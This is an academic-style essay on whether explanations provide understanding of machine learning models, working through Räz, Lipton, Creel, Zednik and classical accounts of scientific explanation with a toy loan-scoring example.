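# Explanation as the means of understanding machine learning phenomena

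## The claim, its source and the terms it uses

In machine learning, programmers make software by choosing a type of model, collecting examples, and running a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the examples well enough. They do not write the decision rule themselves. The resulting models often work well even though nobody, including the people who made them, can say why they produce the outputs they do. The field that tries to fix this is called "interpretability" or "explainable AI", and much of its work is based on the idea that explaining what a model did will make people understand it.

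The usual example is a loan applicant who submits her details, is refused after a program scores them, and asks why. In the United States, the lender must give her the principal reasons. It need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, according to *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's commentary on the rule. For example, the lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without telling her that she had moved in too recently.

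A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how. Telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result could be a suitable way to do this. Providing only the algorithm would not be, because an algorithm on its own is not a concise and intelligible explanation. The court therefore expects an explanation to produce understanding, and accepts that someone can have the complete rule without having an explanation.

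### Räz's sentence and three ways to read it

Tim Räz, a philosopher at the University of Bern, states the general idea behind such demands in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (2024), a chapter written for Durán and Pozzi's *Philosophy of Science for Machine Learning*, which came out in 2026. The chapter asks how interpretability and explanation are related. Räz first observes that "there are different ML [machine learning] phenomena we want to understand", and adds that "understanding may be provided by explanations of these phenomena". He then draws what he calls a simple consequence, that phenomena from different parts of machine learning may need different explanations.

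That makes three claims. There are different phenomena to understand. Explanations may provide the understanding. Different explanations may be appropriate to different phenomena.

Most of the difficulty sits in the claim that explanations may provide understanding, and in particular in the word "may". "May be provided" is much weaker than "can only be provided". A reader could take Räz to mean any of the following:

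- Explanation is *one means* of understanding. Some explanations of some phenomena make some people understand them.
- Explanation is a *sufficient means*. Whoever has an explanation of a phenomenon understands it.
- Explanation is the *only means*. Whoever understands a phenomenon has an explanation of it.

The claim that explanation is sufficient for understanding and the claim that it is the only means of understanding don't imply each other, and a single counterexample would refute either. Explanation is not sufficient if the applicant receives a correct derivation of her refusal and cannot follow it. It is not the only means if an engineer comes to understand why a network behaves as it does without having an explanation. Both cases are compatible with the weaker claim that explanation is one means of understanding.

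Räz's wording commits him only to the modest claim. His other work also suggests this reading. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, hold that understanding *why* something is so requires explanatory information, but that understanding a whole domain of things may require no explanation. His view on whether explanation is sufficient for understanding is less clear. In the chapter he counts an explanation as successful only to the extent that people can grasp it, so "explanation", as he uses the word, already includes a good part of the understanding.

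The modest claim is hard to deny because it rules out so little. For the same reason, it doesn't help a bank or a laboratory decide when to look for an explanation and when something else would work as well.

Räz cites Zachary Lipton, Carlos Zednik and Kathleen Creel in support, each of whom has a view on what people need to know about a learned system. Zachary Lipton, the computer scientist who wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, is a different person from Peter Lipton, a philosopher of science who argued that understanding can come without explanation. Elgin (2010) reports Peter Lipton's argument in *Scientific Understanding*, a review of the book that contains it. A reader who confuses the two will think that Räz is citing a critic of the idea that understanding needs explanation.

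### Explanandum, explanans and phenomenon

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the *explanandum* and the thing that explains it the *explanans*. Räz gives the example of asking why a window shattered and answering that someone threw a rock at it. The shattering is the explanandum and the throw is the explanans. He defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question like this one, but only as a first approximation, since some explanations answer a how-question and some mention no cause.

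"Phenomenon" needs a more careful definition, because not everything a researcher observes is worth explaining. The standard treatment, *Saving the Phenomena* (Bogen and Woodward, 1988), separates phenomena from data. Its simplest example is the melting point of lead, which is a phenomenon, and the thermometer readings used to estimate it, which are data. An experimenter takes many readings, which differ slightly, and estimates the melting point from their average, about 327 degrees Celsius. Any single reading need not equal that average, because it also depends on the purity of the sample, the workings of the thermometer, the attention of the observer and much else. A theory of molecular structure can account for the melting point, but it could not account for everything that affects the readings.

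Data belong to one experimental set-up, whereas phenomena are stable and researchers can detect them in different ways. Physicists at the European laboratory CERN found weak neutral currents, a type of interaction between subatomic particles, using roughly 100 of some 290,000 photographs. Another group found them in 8 of about 330 electronic records of a quite different kind. Bogen and Woodward advise suspecting that an effect is an artefact if it shows up in only one very specialised body of data or changes character with the method of detection.

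The distinction between data and phenomena carries over fairly well to machine learning. If a network classifies 94 per cent of a test set correctly, that figure is data. It depends on the network's random starting weights, the order of the training examples and which examples were in the test set. The fact that networks of this design do well on new examples, run after run, is a phenomenon.

A single output, such as one refusal, looks at first like data too. But Bogen and Woodward let particular events and objects count as phenomena, and a trained credit model will normally return the same refusal for the same application as often as anyone runs it. That is stable enough to ask about. (A chatbot that picks its words partly at random is a less tidy case. There the stable thing is its tendency to answer in a certain way.)

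Some philosophers think the distinction between data and phenomena is too sharp. *Making contact with observations* presents the objection that theories predict data, and potentially explain them, when scientists add suitable auxiliary assumptions. One of its test cases is the melting point of lead. The objection has some force for learned models, because a computer can replay every step from an application to its score, which nobody can do for a thermometer reading. Little is lost by allowing explanations of single outputs as well as of phenomena.

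Machine learning researchers themselves often use "phenomenon" more narrowly, for a surprising observation that clashes with what they expected of neural networks. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, discuss three famous ones:

- *Double descent*: as researchers retrain a network with more and more parameters, its error on new data falls, rises, and then unexpectedly falls again.
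- *Grokking*: a network gets its training examples perfectly right early on but does well on new ones only much later.
- The *lottery ticket hypothesis*: a large untrained network contains a small one that would do just as well if someone trained it alone.

At the NeurIPS 2024 conference, 149 accepted papers named at least one of the three, so we can safely claim that there are different phenomena to understand.

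It is less clear whether each of these effects deserves its own explanation. Jeffares and van der Schaar think that the effects rarely matter in practice, and that researchers should use them to test broad theories of deep learning instead of solving each as a separate puzzle. Some of the details they collect would also trouble Bogen and Woodward. Double descent appears when researchers measure a model's complexity by counting parameters, which may be a poor measure. Grokking looks dramatic partly because researchers plot accuracy, and the training loss curves look less remarkable. This doesn't make the effects unreal, but anyone who wants to explain them should first work out how much of each comes from the network rather than the choice of plot.

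This is all consistent with Räz, who says only that different explanations *may* be appropriate. But it is a reason not to assume that every new phenomenon needs a new kind of explanation.

### The five parts of supervised learning, and a toy lender

To sort phenomena, Räz divides supervised learning, the branch of machine learning in which the examples come with correct answers, into five parts. A small invented lender shows what they are. It looks at two things, an applicant's income *x* in tens of thousands and the number *m* of payments she has missed, and approves the loan when

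2*x* − 3*m* ≥ 0.

An applicant who earns 40,000 and has missed three payments scores 8 − 9 = −1, and the lender refuses her.

| Part | What it is | In the toy lender | A question someone might ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S*, the system in the world | What the model is meant to capture | Borrowers, and whether they repay | Why do people who have missed payments default more often? |
| *D*, the dataset | Pairs of inputs and correct answers, sampled from *S* | Old loans, each with income, missed payments and outcome | Why are there so few young borrowers in the records? |
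| *F*, the predictor function | The mapping from inputs to outputs | Every combination of income and missed payments, with "approve" or "refuse" beside it | Why does this application get a refusal? |
| *M*, the model | The thing that computes *F* | The weighted sum, with weights 2 and −3 and a cut-off at 0 | What does the weight of −3 do? |
| *O*, the optimisation procedure | The method that sets the numbers inside *M* | The fitting routine that arrived at 2 and −3 | Why did it settle on these weights? |

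Someone samples *D* from *S*. The procedure *O* then adjusts *M* so that the function *M* computes, *F*, comes as close as possible to the answers in *D*, as measured by a loss function. The engineers usually hold back some of the data, and the model generalises well if *F* is also accurate on these unseen cases.

*F* and *M* should be kept separate, although people easily confuse them. A rival lender could double both weights and approve when 4*x* − 6*m* ≥ 0, or it could look up each applicant in a long printed list instead of using a formula. These two models differ from each other and from the original, but all three compute the same function. *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan 2022) gives a similar example from programming. A computer can calculate a factorial such as 7! recursively, by stacking up multiplications and carrying them out at the end, or iteratively, by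 keeping a running product. Both methods give the same answer. An explanation can therefore be right about what a model outputs but wrong about how the model computes it.

The toy resembles some models used in real lending. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that the American credit-scoring company FICO trained its models by logistic regression, which also adds up weighted inputs, and gave interpretability as a reason for the choice. The inputs included the number of late payments.

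An American lender could probably stop at "missed payments", which names a factor it really scored. To meet the European standard, it might add that the formula would have approved the applicant with two missed payments instead of three (8 − 6 = 2), or with an income of 45,000 (9 − 9 = 0). Someone who knows the whole formula can go further than either answer and say that each missed payment lowers any applicant's score by the same amount that 15,000 of income raises it.

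Even that might not satisfy her. Beisbart and Räz suspect that people who claim a right to explanation mostly want a justification, meaning the reasons that make the decision a proper one. The weight of −3 explains the refusal, but it doesn't show whether a lender ought to treat a missed payment so harshly. Nobody can judge that without some explanation of how the decision came about.

Räz's scheme is deliberately rough. He notes that it leaves out who uses a model and for what, and that large language models may have overtaken classical supervised learning. The correct answers used to train those models come from the text itself, typically as the next word to be predicted, but training still involves a dataset, a function, a model and an optimisation procedure.

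### Understanding a model and understanding with one

Unlike the other questions in the table, the question of why people who have missed payments default more often is about borrowers, and the lender's formula does not answer it. Carelessness might cause both the missed payments and the later default, or losing a job might. The formula would be the same in either case, so even someone who understood it perfectly could not tell from it which is true.

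Philosophers therefore distinguish understanding *of* a model from understanding *with* a model. In Räz's terms, people who seek understanding of a model want to explain something about *F*, *M* or *O*, while those who seek understanding with a model want to use it to explain something about *D* or *S*.

Sullivan's paper on understanding with models starts from a simulation by Thomas Schelling, who put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if more than 70 per cent of its neighbours were of the other kind. The board ends up segregated. The simulation is easy to follow, and it shows how segregation *could* arise from mild individual preferences. Explaining why an actual city is segregated also requires evidence that such preferences drive real moves. Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence *link uncertainty*.

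Sullivan then turns to Deep Patient, a neural network trained on the medical records of over 700,000 people. It predicted illnesses, including schizophrenia, more accurately than competing models, but one of its makers admitted that they did not know how it worked. Sullivan thinks the main obstacle to understanding disease with the network is again link uncertainty, not this opacity. Too little evidence connects the network's patterns to what happens in the illness. She does grant that a model would be of very limited help if people knew only its inputs and outputs.

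In *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, Räz and Beisbart (2022) reply that poor understanding of neural networks does limit what scientists can understand with them. The dispute is still open, and Beisbart tries to resolve it in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* by asking under what conditions networks give people explanatory understanding of the world.

Räz's sentence is about understanding models. Its "ML phenomena" are facts about what a learned system does and how training made it do that. The refused applicant wants to know one of these facts, namely why the lender's program turned her down. Her question is about *F*, and she can get a full answer without learning anything about why other people fail to repay their loans.

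## What Lipton, Creel and Zednik say must be known about a learned system

Somebody has to know something about the program before anyone can tell the refused applicant why it turned her down. Räz cites Lipton, Creel and Zednik at this point, but they ask different questions. Lipton sorts out what his fellow computer scientists have meant when they call a model interpretable. Kathleen Creel, a philosopher of science, asks what skilled scientists need to know about their own software. Carlos Zednik, also a philosopher, asks what everybody involved needs to know, from the bank clerk to the regulator.

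### Why a good test score is not enough

Engineers can score a model on held-back data without interpreting it. Lipton infers that people who still ask for an interpretation must want something the score doesn't measure. He thinks the training goal usually differs from people's real-world goal. For example, an employer wants a hiring program to find productive staff but also to act ethically and lawfully, and nobody knows how to write ethics as a quantity for training to minimise.

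Lipton finds five such purposes in the literature. One is trust, which he thinks is about as unclear as interpretability itself. If trusting a model only means being confident that it will do well, a high enough test score should suffice. But people might also care which cases it gets right. Nothing is lost by handing control to a model that makes mistakes only where people do, while a model that gets easy cases wrong may always need a supervisor.

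Researchers also hope that the associations a model learns, such as the one between smoking and lung cancer, will suggest causal hypotheses to test. They also want to know whether a model will keep working when conditions change, which Lipton calls transferability. His example is a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. This was correct for the patients in the records, presumably because doctors had treated those with asthma more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma might lose that treatment, and the prediction would stop being true.

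The remaining purposes are information and fairness. A doctor may want a program to help her think, and a diagnosis alone does little for her, just as a PhD student learns little from an adviser who only names a conference to send a paper to. A judge who relies on a program to predict whether someone will reoffend should want to know that it doesn't discriminate by race, and its accuracy is little evidence of that.

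One person can have several of these purposes, and they can require different knowledge. Lipton mentions two reasons a refused loan applicant might want an explanation: to strengthen her next application, or to contest a false premise. To contest the decision, she needs specific claims that she could show to be wrong, and a way to get the decision changed if she succeeds. To strengthen her application, she only needs to know what the formula responds to, even if the response makes little sense. For example, borrowers can improve their debt ratio, one of the inputs to an American credit score, by asking for a higher credit limit and spending the same as before, which doesn't make them any better able to repay a loan. So an explanation that helps the applicant can make the model less useful to the lender.

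### Transparent models and explanations added afterwards

Lipton groups the proposed remedies into *transparency*, which is about how the model works, and *post-hoc explanations*, which are about what else people can learn from a trained model. Post-hoc explanations need not show how the model works.

Lipton looks for transparency in the whole model, in its parts and in the way engineers trained it. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take an input and the model's numbers and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation needed to produce the output. The toy lender easily meets this standard. Simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its type. A linear formula with thousands of inputs would not be simulatable, and a compact neural network may be easier to simulate than a long list of rules.

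A model is *decomposable* if each input, number and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own. The weight of −3 in the toy lender seems to have one, since it measures how strongly a missed payment counts against an applicant. Lipton warns that such readings are fragile. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can come out positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. (Presumably the people at greatest risk are also the likeliest to get vaccinated, so a model that knows nothing else about them makes the vaccine look harmful.)

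*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For linear models, training provably converges to a single solution, even on unseen data. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep networks.

A model can have one of these properties and lack another. Engineers often have to give a linear model heavily processed inputs to match a deep network's accuracy, and those inputs mean little to people. The linear model is then still algorithmically transparent but no longer decomposable. Lipton therefore rejects the popular claim that linear models are simply more interpretable than deep networks. He wants anyone who calls a model interpretable to specify in what sense.

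Post-hoc explanations can be text, pictures of what a network has learned, accounts of what a single output depends on, or similar examples. A program that classifies a tumour as malignant might show the doctor other tumours that its network represents similarly. Lipton compares post-hoc explanation to how people explain themselves. Humans have none of his three kinds of transparency, and they may explain a decision through a process quite separate from the one that produced it.

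Journalists and social scientists have found that when institutions attribute hiring and admissions decisions to "leadership" or "originality", these words often disguise discrimination by race or gender. Post-hoc explanations of models can mislead in a similar way. One research group trained a model to describe a game-playing program's strategy in words, using explanations from human players. Because the model was trained to match those explanations, its own may not describe what the program did, however plausible they sound.

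Lipton complains that the literature had avoided the question of what makes such an explanation correct, sometimes by asking people which explanations they prefer. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to gain understanding from explanations, because people may well prefer an explanation because it makes them feel that they understand, and that feeling is not evidence that the explanation is correct.

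### Knowing the rule, the code and the run

Lipton's three kinds of transparency all concern a model on paper: its size, its parts and its training. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, also considers what happens when someone turns the model into software and runs it. She focuses on software that is opaque even to the experts who make and use it, and sets aside cases where companies keep their code secret or users lack the training to read it.

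Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, for example, keep only about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions they detect each second. Some were considering deep learning for the sorting, but others called it "a nightmare" that nobody would then be able to reconstruct why the software had kept one collision and thrown away another.

Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about such software. The first, *functional transparency*, is knowing which algorithm the program carries out, that is, the high-level rules that take it from input to output. Climate models often lack it. Scientists build them from separate models of the air, oceans, ice, clouds and so on, and when these don't work together, they add kludges, which are patches that make the program run but have no basis in theory. After enough patching, a model may follow a different algorithm from the one it seems to follow. Creel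 takes this example from the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg, who treat kludging as the main source of opacity, though she thinks it is only one source.

*Structural transparency* means knowing how the code carries out the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model with two standard cosmology packages, CLASS and CAMB, and compared the results. The comparison uncovered coding errors, and the scientists also had to check details such as the accuracy of the numerical integration before the packages agreed. Cosmologists had been using the software without knowing about the integration errors, which they could not have found by studying the algorithm because the errors were in how the code carried it out.

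The case is a little awkward for Creel, because the scientists noticed the problem by comparing outputs, which anyone can do with two completely opaque programs. Transparency matters afterwards, when someone has to find out which package is wrong and where.

*Run transparency* means knowing what happened when a program ran on a particular occasion, including what happened in the hardware and the data. In telescopes carried by balloons, for example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data, even if the algorithm and the code are faultless. Creel also includes biased data here. Some American courts use risk scores that count a defendant's earlier arrests. If the police are more likely to arrest people of one race for the same crimes, the scores will reflect that, and nobody will discover it by reading the code.

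The toy lender shows why an ordinary applicant might care most about run transparency. Suppose a clerk typed in three missed payments for a woman who had missed none, so her score came out as −1 instead of 8. The formula is the one the lender intended and the code carries it out correctly, so only somebody who looks at her particular case will find the mistake.

Creel argues that people can have any of the three without the others. For example, an engineer who has the weights of a small deep network can take a new image, work out how each artificial neuron will respond, and predict the classification. In that sense she knows how the code does its job. But she may still not know why the network classifies the image correctly, or how much each neuron contributed, in which case she lacks functional transparency. Creel is objecting to the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys, who had expected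 that breaking a process into acceptable steps would also reveal the algorithm. Creel replies that anyone can break any program into steps, and that doing so often reveals very little.

Creel makes a related objection to Lipton's simulatability. Suppose a model is very complicated but has one simple path through it, such as a path that leads to an error message. Someone who follows that path has worked through every calculation from an input to an output but has learned almost nothing about the rest of the model. Whether a model counted as transparent would then depend on how simple its simplest path happened to be.

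Lipton can answer part of Creel's objection. She concedes that he may have meant every path, and he notices that a decision tree can be huge even though each path through it is short. He suggests that there may be two sorts of simulatability, one for the size of the model and one for the work of computing an output. But this doesn't answer her more general point that a program may have infinitely many possible inputs, so nobody can get to know it by following one path after another. For Creel, predicting what the program will do with a new input, or tracing an unexpected result to its source, requires something like a map of the parts and how they work together.

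### Opaque to whom?

Since Creel's scientists are experts, she can discuss whether a program is transparent without asking to whom. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, asks "to whom?" first. He starts from a definition that Humphreys (2009) gives in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is *essentially* opaque to her if, given her nature, she could not know them all.

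Humphreys was writing about scientific simulations, which do so many calculations so quickly that no person or group could check them all. He says little about what makes an element relevant, except that it depends on the kind of process. One reader of a mathematical proof may need a step that another finds too trivial to include. Knowing more elements doesn't always help. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagines a computer that could follow every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a mountain of tape, and Weinberg asks how anyone would recognise the turbulence or temperature in it.

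Zednik explains what "element" and "relevant" mean in this definition. An element might be a step between input and output, and he writes that it is relevant if the person knows it and can cite it to explain another element or the output. That can't be quite right, because if people had to know an element for it to be relevant, nobody could be ignorant of a relevant element, and no system would be opaque to anyone. He must mean elements that a person could use in an explanation if she knew them. On this reading, a system is opaque to someone who doesn't know the elements she would need to explain it.

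Different people need explanations in different terms. Developers usually have access to every number inside a network, yet they are often the first to ask for an explanation. A customer would learn nothing from the numbers but might be satisfied with an explanation that refers to her income and address. Zednik compares this to explanations of human behaviour, which can refer to neurons, computations, or beliefs and desires. He regards all of these as legitimate, as he does explanations of computers in terms of hardware, mathematics or reasons, though they aren't equally useful to everyone.

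This makes opacity depend on the person as well as the system. Alvarado (2021) disagrees, arguing in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from the limitations of the people involved. If so, better training or clearer documents will not remove it.

### Six people and four questions

Zednik uses the work of David Marr, who studied vision, to work out who needs to know what about a learned system. Marr had an account of how to explain anything that processes information, whether a brain or a cash register. He distinguished three levels of analysis, which Zednik turns into four questions.

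The *computational* level covers two of the questions. The first is *what* the system does, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. The second is *why* it does that, meaning what its inputs and outputs correspond to in the world and whether its behaviour matches some real regularity there. The *algorithmic* level covers *how* the system gets from input to output, and the *implementational* level covers *where* this happens physically.

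For the toy lender, the answer to the what-question is that an income of 40,000 and three missed payments lead to a refusal. The answer to the why-question might be that earlier borrowers with similar records often failed to repay, and that the formula reflects this pattern. The answer to the how-question is that the program multiplies, subtracts and compares the result with zero. The answer to the where-question might be a server in another country.

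Zednik uses "why" more narrowly than people ordinarily do. An applicant who asks a bank "why did you refuse me?" could want an answer to any of the first three questions, and a bank that interpreted "why" in Zednik's sense could easily answer the wrong one.

For complicated systems, the how-question is the hardest to answer, because people can rarely learn much from the individual weights. Zednik discusses Hupkes and colleagues' study of networks that evaluate sums with nested brackets, such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). There are at least two ways to do this. One is to work out each bracket before using its result: 2 − 3 = −1, then −1 + 7 = 6, then 5 − 6 = −1. The other is to keep a running total from left to right, switching plus and minus signs where the brackets require it: 5 − 2 = 3, then 3 + 3 = 6, then 6 − 7 = −1.

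Both methods give the same final answer, so the output doesn't show which one a network uses. But just after reading the 3, the network should hold −1 if it uses the first method and 6 if it uses the second. The researchers trained a second network to read such intermediate values from the first network's internal activity, and the values fitted the running total better.

Zednik takes a list of six roles from Tomsett and colleagues and applies it to a system that scores loan applications for risk.

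| Role | At the bank | What can go wrong if they lack the knowledge | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The teller who enters the application | Types the date of birth in the wrong order and gets a meaningless score | What? |
| Executor | The back-office employee who decides | Doesn't realise that 0.794 is a high risk | Why? |
| Decision-subject | The applicant | Can't find out which factors counted against her | Why? |
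| Data-subject | Earlier customers whose records trained the system | Can't find out what information about them it contains | Why? |
| Examiner | A regulator or lawyer | Can't tell whether the system links foreign birth to risk | Why? |
| Creator | The engineers who build and maintain it | Can't efficiently change what it does | How? Where? |

Most people on this list need to know about the things that the system's variables stand for, such as incomes, addresses and risks, and don't need to look inside the system. This usefully corrects the metaphor of the black box, which suggests that seeing inside would solve everyone's problem.

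The table simplifies real cases, as Zednik partly admits. Customers may ask where a company processes their data, because data laws differ between countries. After a fatal crash, investigators may need to know where a self-driving car stored its last few moments of data. Zednik gives examiners the why-question in his main discussion but the how-question in his conclusion, and they probably need both. For example, a regulator who suspects that a system uses home addresses as a stand-in for ethnicity may have to look at the steps between input and output.

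Zednik's treatment of applicants is less convincing. He says they are entitled to know which factors mattered, because their data belong to them, but not how the system represents and processes those factors, because the processing belongs to the company. This argument about property doesn't show that the inner workings would be useless to an applicant, and Räz objects that they can help explain an output even to someone with no interest in them for their own sake. The European court's later ruling in the Austrian case, which also covers how a company uses the data, seems to go further than Zednik would.

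The four questions also leave out the optimisation procedure *O*, one of Räz's five parts. The what-question is about the predictor function *F*, the how-question is about the model *M*, and the why-question connects *F* with the data or the world. Zednik distinguishes the program that a trained system carries out from the learning algorithm that produced it, and his how-question is only about the program. An engineer who wants to know why training arrived at these weights rather than others needs a different notion, such as Lipton's algorithmic transparency.

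Researchers may also want to know how a network works without having any of the six roles in mind. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* describes the usual view, in which computational methods deliver explanations to particular stakeholders, as "crucially incomplete", and argues that coordinated research strategies need attention too.

### What a heatmap can and cannot answer

Zednik uses the four questions to judge particular techniques. An *input heatmap* highlights the parts of an input that were most responsible for the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation, one method for making these heatmaps, works backwards from the network's output. At each layer it calculates how much each unit contributed to the activity in the layer after it, until it reaches the pixels of the image.

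This gives a detailed answer to the what-question. In the loan system, a teller who saw a suspiciously high risk score could first check the inputs most responsible for it. A badly formatted date of birth is more likely to be the cause than a misspelt surname. Hackers can use the same information to work out which small changes to an input will produce a wrong output.

A viewer can use a heatmap to answer the why-question only if they recognise what it highlights. Zednik gives the example of a network that reads handwritten digits. The highlighted pixels look like a 2, so he concludes that the network outputs "2" because the image shows a 2. He also retells a story, probably apocryphal, about a network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. The training photographs showed all the friendly tanks in sunshine and all the enemy tanks under cloud, so the network learned to recognise the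 weather instead. A heatmap would probably have highlighted the clouds, and the army would have known not to trust the network.

The tank example is much better than the digit example. In a picture of a handwritten 2, nearly everything except the background belongs to the 2, so a method that only marked the ink would produce an equally convincing map. The army would learn something from a map that highlighted clouds, because nobody was expecting them.

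Networks often find subtle patterns that people don't recognise and have no name for, and nobody can answer the why-question from a heatmap of such a pattern. A heatmap also leaves the how-question unanswered, because it omits everything between the input and the output. An engineer may learn from a heatmap that the network depends too heavily on a few pixels, but she will normally need another technique to find out how to change this.

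Creel's doctoral dissertation, *Opening the Black Box* (2021), goes further and argues that highlighting the important parts of an input is misleading on its own. One must also explain why the other parts don't matter and why the output stays the same when the input changes slightly. Lipton had noticed a related problem with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that would most affect the output if altered. Each map applies to only one image, and moving a single pixel can change the map a great deal.

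Even when people recognise something in a picture, they may disagree about what it means. Creel describes how researchers at Google started with random noise and repeatedly adjusted it towards what a network would classify as a dumbbell. The resulting pictures showed dumbbells with arms attached. The researchers suspected that the network had never seen a dumbbell without someone holding it, and they treated the arms as a mistake to correct. Creel agrees that the pictures revealed something about the training data, and counts this as run transparency. But she points out that dumbbells exist for people to lift, so the researchers called the arms a mistake because of their own idea of a dumbbell, not because of anything in the pictures.

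### How far the three support Räz's claim

Räz gives no argument that the three share a view, and on the relation between explanation and understanding they don't.

Lipton uses the word "understanding" in its everyday sense and offers no theory of it. He comes closest to a criterion when he remarks that, to understand a model fully, someone should be able to work through its calculations. He also tends to put understanding and explanation on opposite sides of his main division. Transparency involves "some sense of understanding the mechanism by which the model works", whereas post-hoc explanations may give people useful information about a prediction without revealing the mechanism.

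This fits Räz's sentence if it means that explanation is one means of understanding, but not if it means that explanation is sufficient, because Lipton's main worry about post-hoc explanations is that people will accept plausible ones that are wrong.

Creel is more interested in what people need in order to give an explanation. According to some leading accounts of scientific explanation, explaining what a thing does means describing its mechanism, which is its parts and how they interact to produce the result. Someone who can see only a system's inputs and outputs can't do this. So if good causal explanations have to identify mechanisms, they require some transparency.

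Someone with a different account of explanation can reject this conclusion, and Creel herself accepts explanations that don't describe a mechanism. One of her examples is LIME, which approximates a complicated model's behaviour around a single case with a much simpler formula. It can give a doctor a short list of the symptoms that mattered most for a diagnosis. The diagnostic system never used such a list, but Creel thinks the list still gives the doctor some functional transparency. Here the transparency results from the explanation, so Creel makes transparency a precondition of mechanistic explanation but not of explanation in general.

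She also denies that full access to a system is enough. She says a complete record of the diagnostic system's steps would be useless to the doctors, because the factors it weighs differ so much in kind and number from the reasons people give each other. This is probably the best support for Räz in any of the three. Someone who has all the information and still doesn't understand may be missing an explanation in human terms.

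Zednik ties explanation most closely to the knowledge people need. He says that a person who lacks knowledge her role requires should look for an explanation, and that finding one makes the system transparent to her. But this is partly true by definition, because he has already defined the relevant elements as the ones she can use to explain something. He also promises her only knowledge. He lists the relation between explanation and understanding among the questions that remain unclear, and he offers no theory of understanding either.

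The bank teller has to know that the system takes dates with the year first. She can learn this from a manual without learning the reason for it. For Zednik, that knowledge makes the system transparent to her in the way her job requires. If what she read in the manual counts as an explanation, then people can have an explanation without understanding much, and if it doesn't, then some people can do their jobs without one.

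Zednik even accepts that in some cases the person affected never learns the relevant facts. Some systems may be so complicated that only specialists can explain them, and a court might then have to rely on an expert witness to protect an applicant's rights. The applicant would still benefit from the explanation, though the expert would be the one who understood it.

So the view that Räz attributes to the three is largely his own synthesis. They do support his claim that there are many things to know about a learned system, and Creel and Zednik both think that different purposes call for different explanations. But Räz has to defend the step from explanation to understanding himself. Beisbart and Räz recognise that this step depends on what explanation and understanding are. Creel raises the same problem in a footnote about decomposability, complaining that Lipton wants every part of a model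 to have an "intuitive explanation" but never specifies what kind of explanation would be good enough.

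## What makes something an explanation of a network's behaviour

Philosophers of science have many answers to Creel's complaint. Since the 1940s they have proposed at least a dozen accounts of what an explanation is, mostly with the natural sciences in mind. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that people who want to explain neural networks should use these accounts instead of inventing new ones. The accounts they consider all include something to be explained (the explanandum), something that explains it (the explanans), and a process that connects the two. They differ on what the explanans must contain and how it must connect to the explanandum.

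### Laws and statistics

In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that explaining something means deducing it from true premises, at least one of which is a law that the deduction needs. Suppose a steel ball rolls across a table when someone brings a magnet near it. On their account, we explain the ball's movement by deducing it from the law that magnets attract ferrous metals and the facts about the ball and the magnet, such as that the ball is steel and the magnet is near it.

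The toy lender's refusal fits the pattern:

1. The program approves an application if 2*x* − 3*m* ≥ 0, and refuses it otherwise.
2. This applicant has *x* = 4 and *m* = 3.
3. 2 × 4 − 3 × 3 = 8 − 9 = −1, which is below 0.
4. So the program refuses the application.

The first line serves as a law, but it is doubtful that it is one. Hempel required laws to be general, to mention no particular things, and to do more than summarise a finite list of cases. The lender's rule meets the last requirement, because it covers combinations of income and missed payments that nobody has ever submitted. But it is about one company's program, which the company could change tomorrow, so it is probably "law-like" at most.

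Even when the laws are good, the account counts too many deductions as explanations. "The program refuses everyone with these figures who applies on a Tuesday" is true, and if the applicant applied on a Tuesday, her refusal follows from it, but the day had nothing to do with the decision. The deduction also works backwards. From the score of −1 and the three missed payments, anyone can work out that 2*x* = −1 + 9 = 8, so her income is 40,000, but nobody thinks her score explains her income.

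Hempel later added a statistical version, in which the premises only make the explanandum highly probable. For example, a patient's mutated *BRCA1* gene, together with the high rate of breast cancer among people who have the mutation, may explain why she has the disease. An outsider who knows only that the lender refuses 95 per cent of applicants with three missed payments could explain the refusal in the same way. Her explanation would omit income, which is presumably why the lender accepted the other 5 per cent.

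Erasmus and colleagues use the statistical account to explain why a network is accurate. They treat details of the training procedure as the statistical laws and details of the training data as the facts. The philosopher Andrés Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, objects that Hempel wanted to explain single events, and that nobody has shown how details of a training procedure could be laws. Laws that link inputs to outputs don't help much either, because saying that a program is reliable, and therefore very likely to recognise cats, doesn't explain how it recognised a cat.

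### Causes, mechanisms and interventions

Wesley Salmon thought the missing requirement was causation. In his account, explaining an event means showing how it fits into the causal structure of the world, which consists of processes and interactions. A causal process, such as a moving particle, can carry a mark, or its own structure, continuously through space and time, which a moving shadow can't do. An interaction happens when two processes meet and change each other, as when a sound wave meets the inverted copy produced by noise-cancelling headphones.

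In Erasmus and colleagues' example, a network that reads mammograms, the causal processes are the image entering the network and the operations of each layer, and the interactions are the signals between artificial neurons. Páez replies that this is only an analogy, because these signals are numbers. Real causal processes occur in the computer's circuits, but the same program can use different physical components each time it runs.

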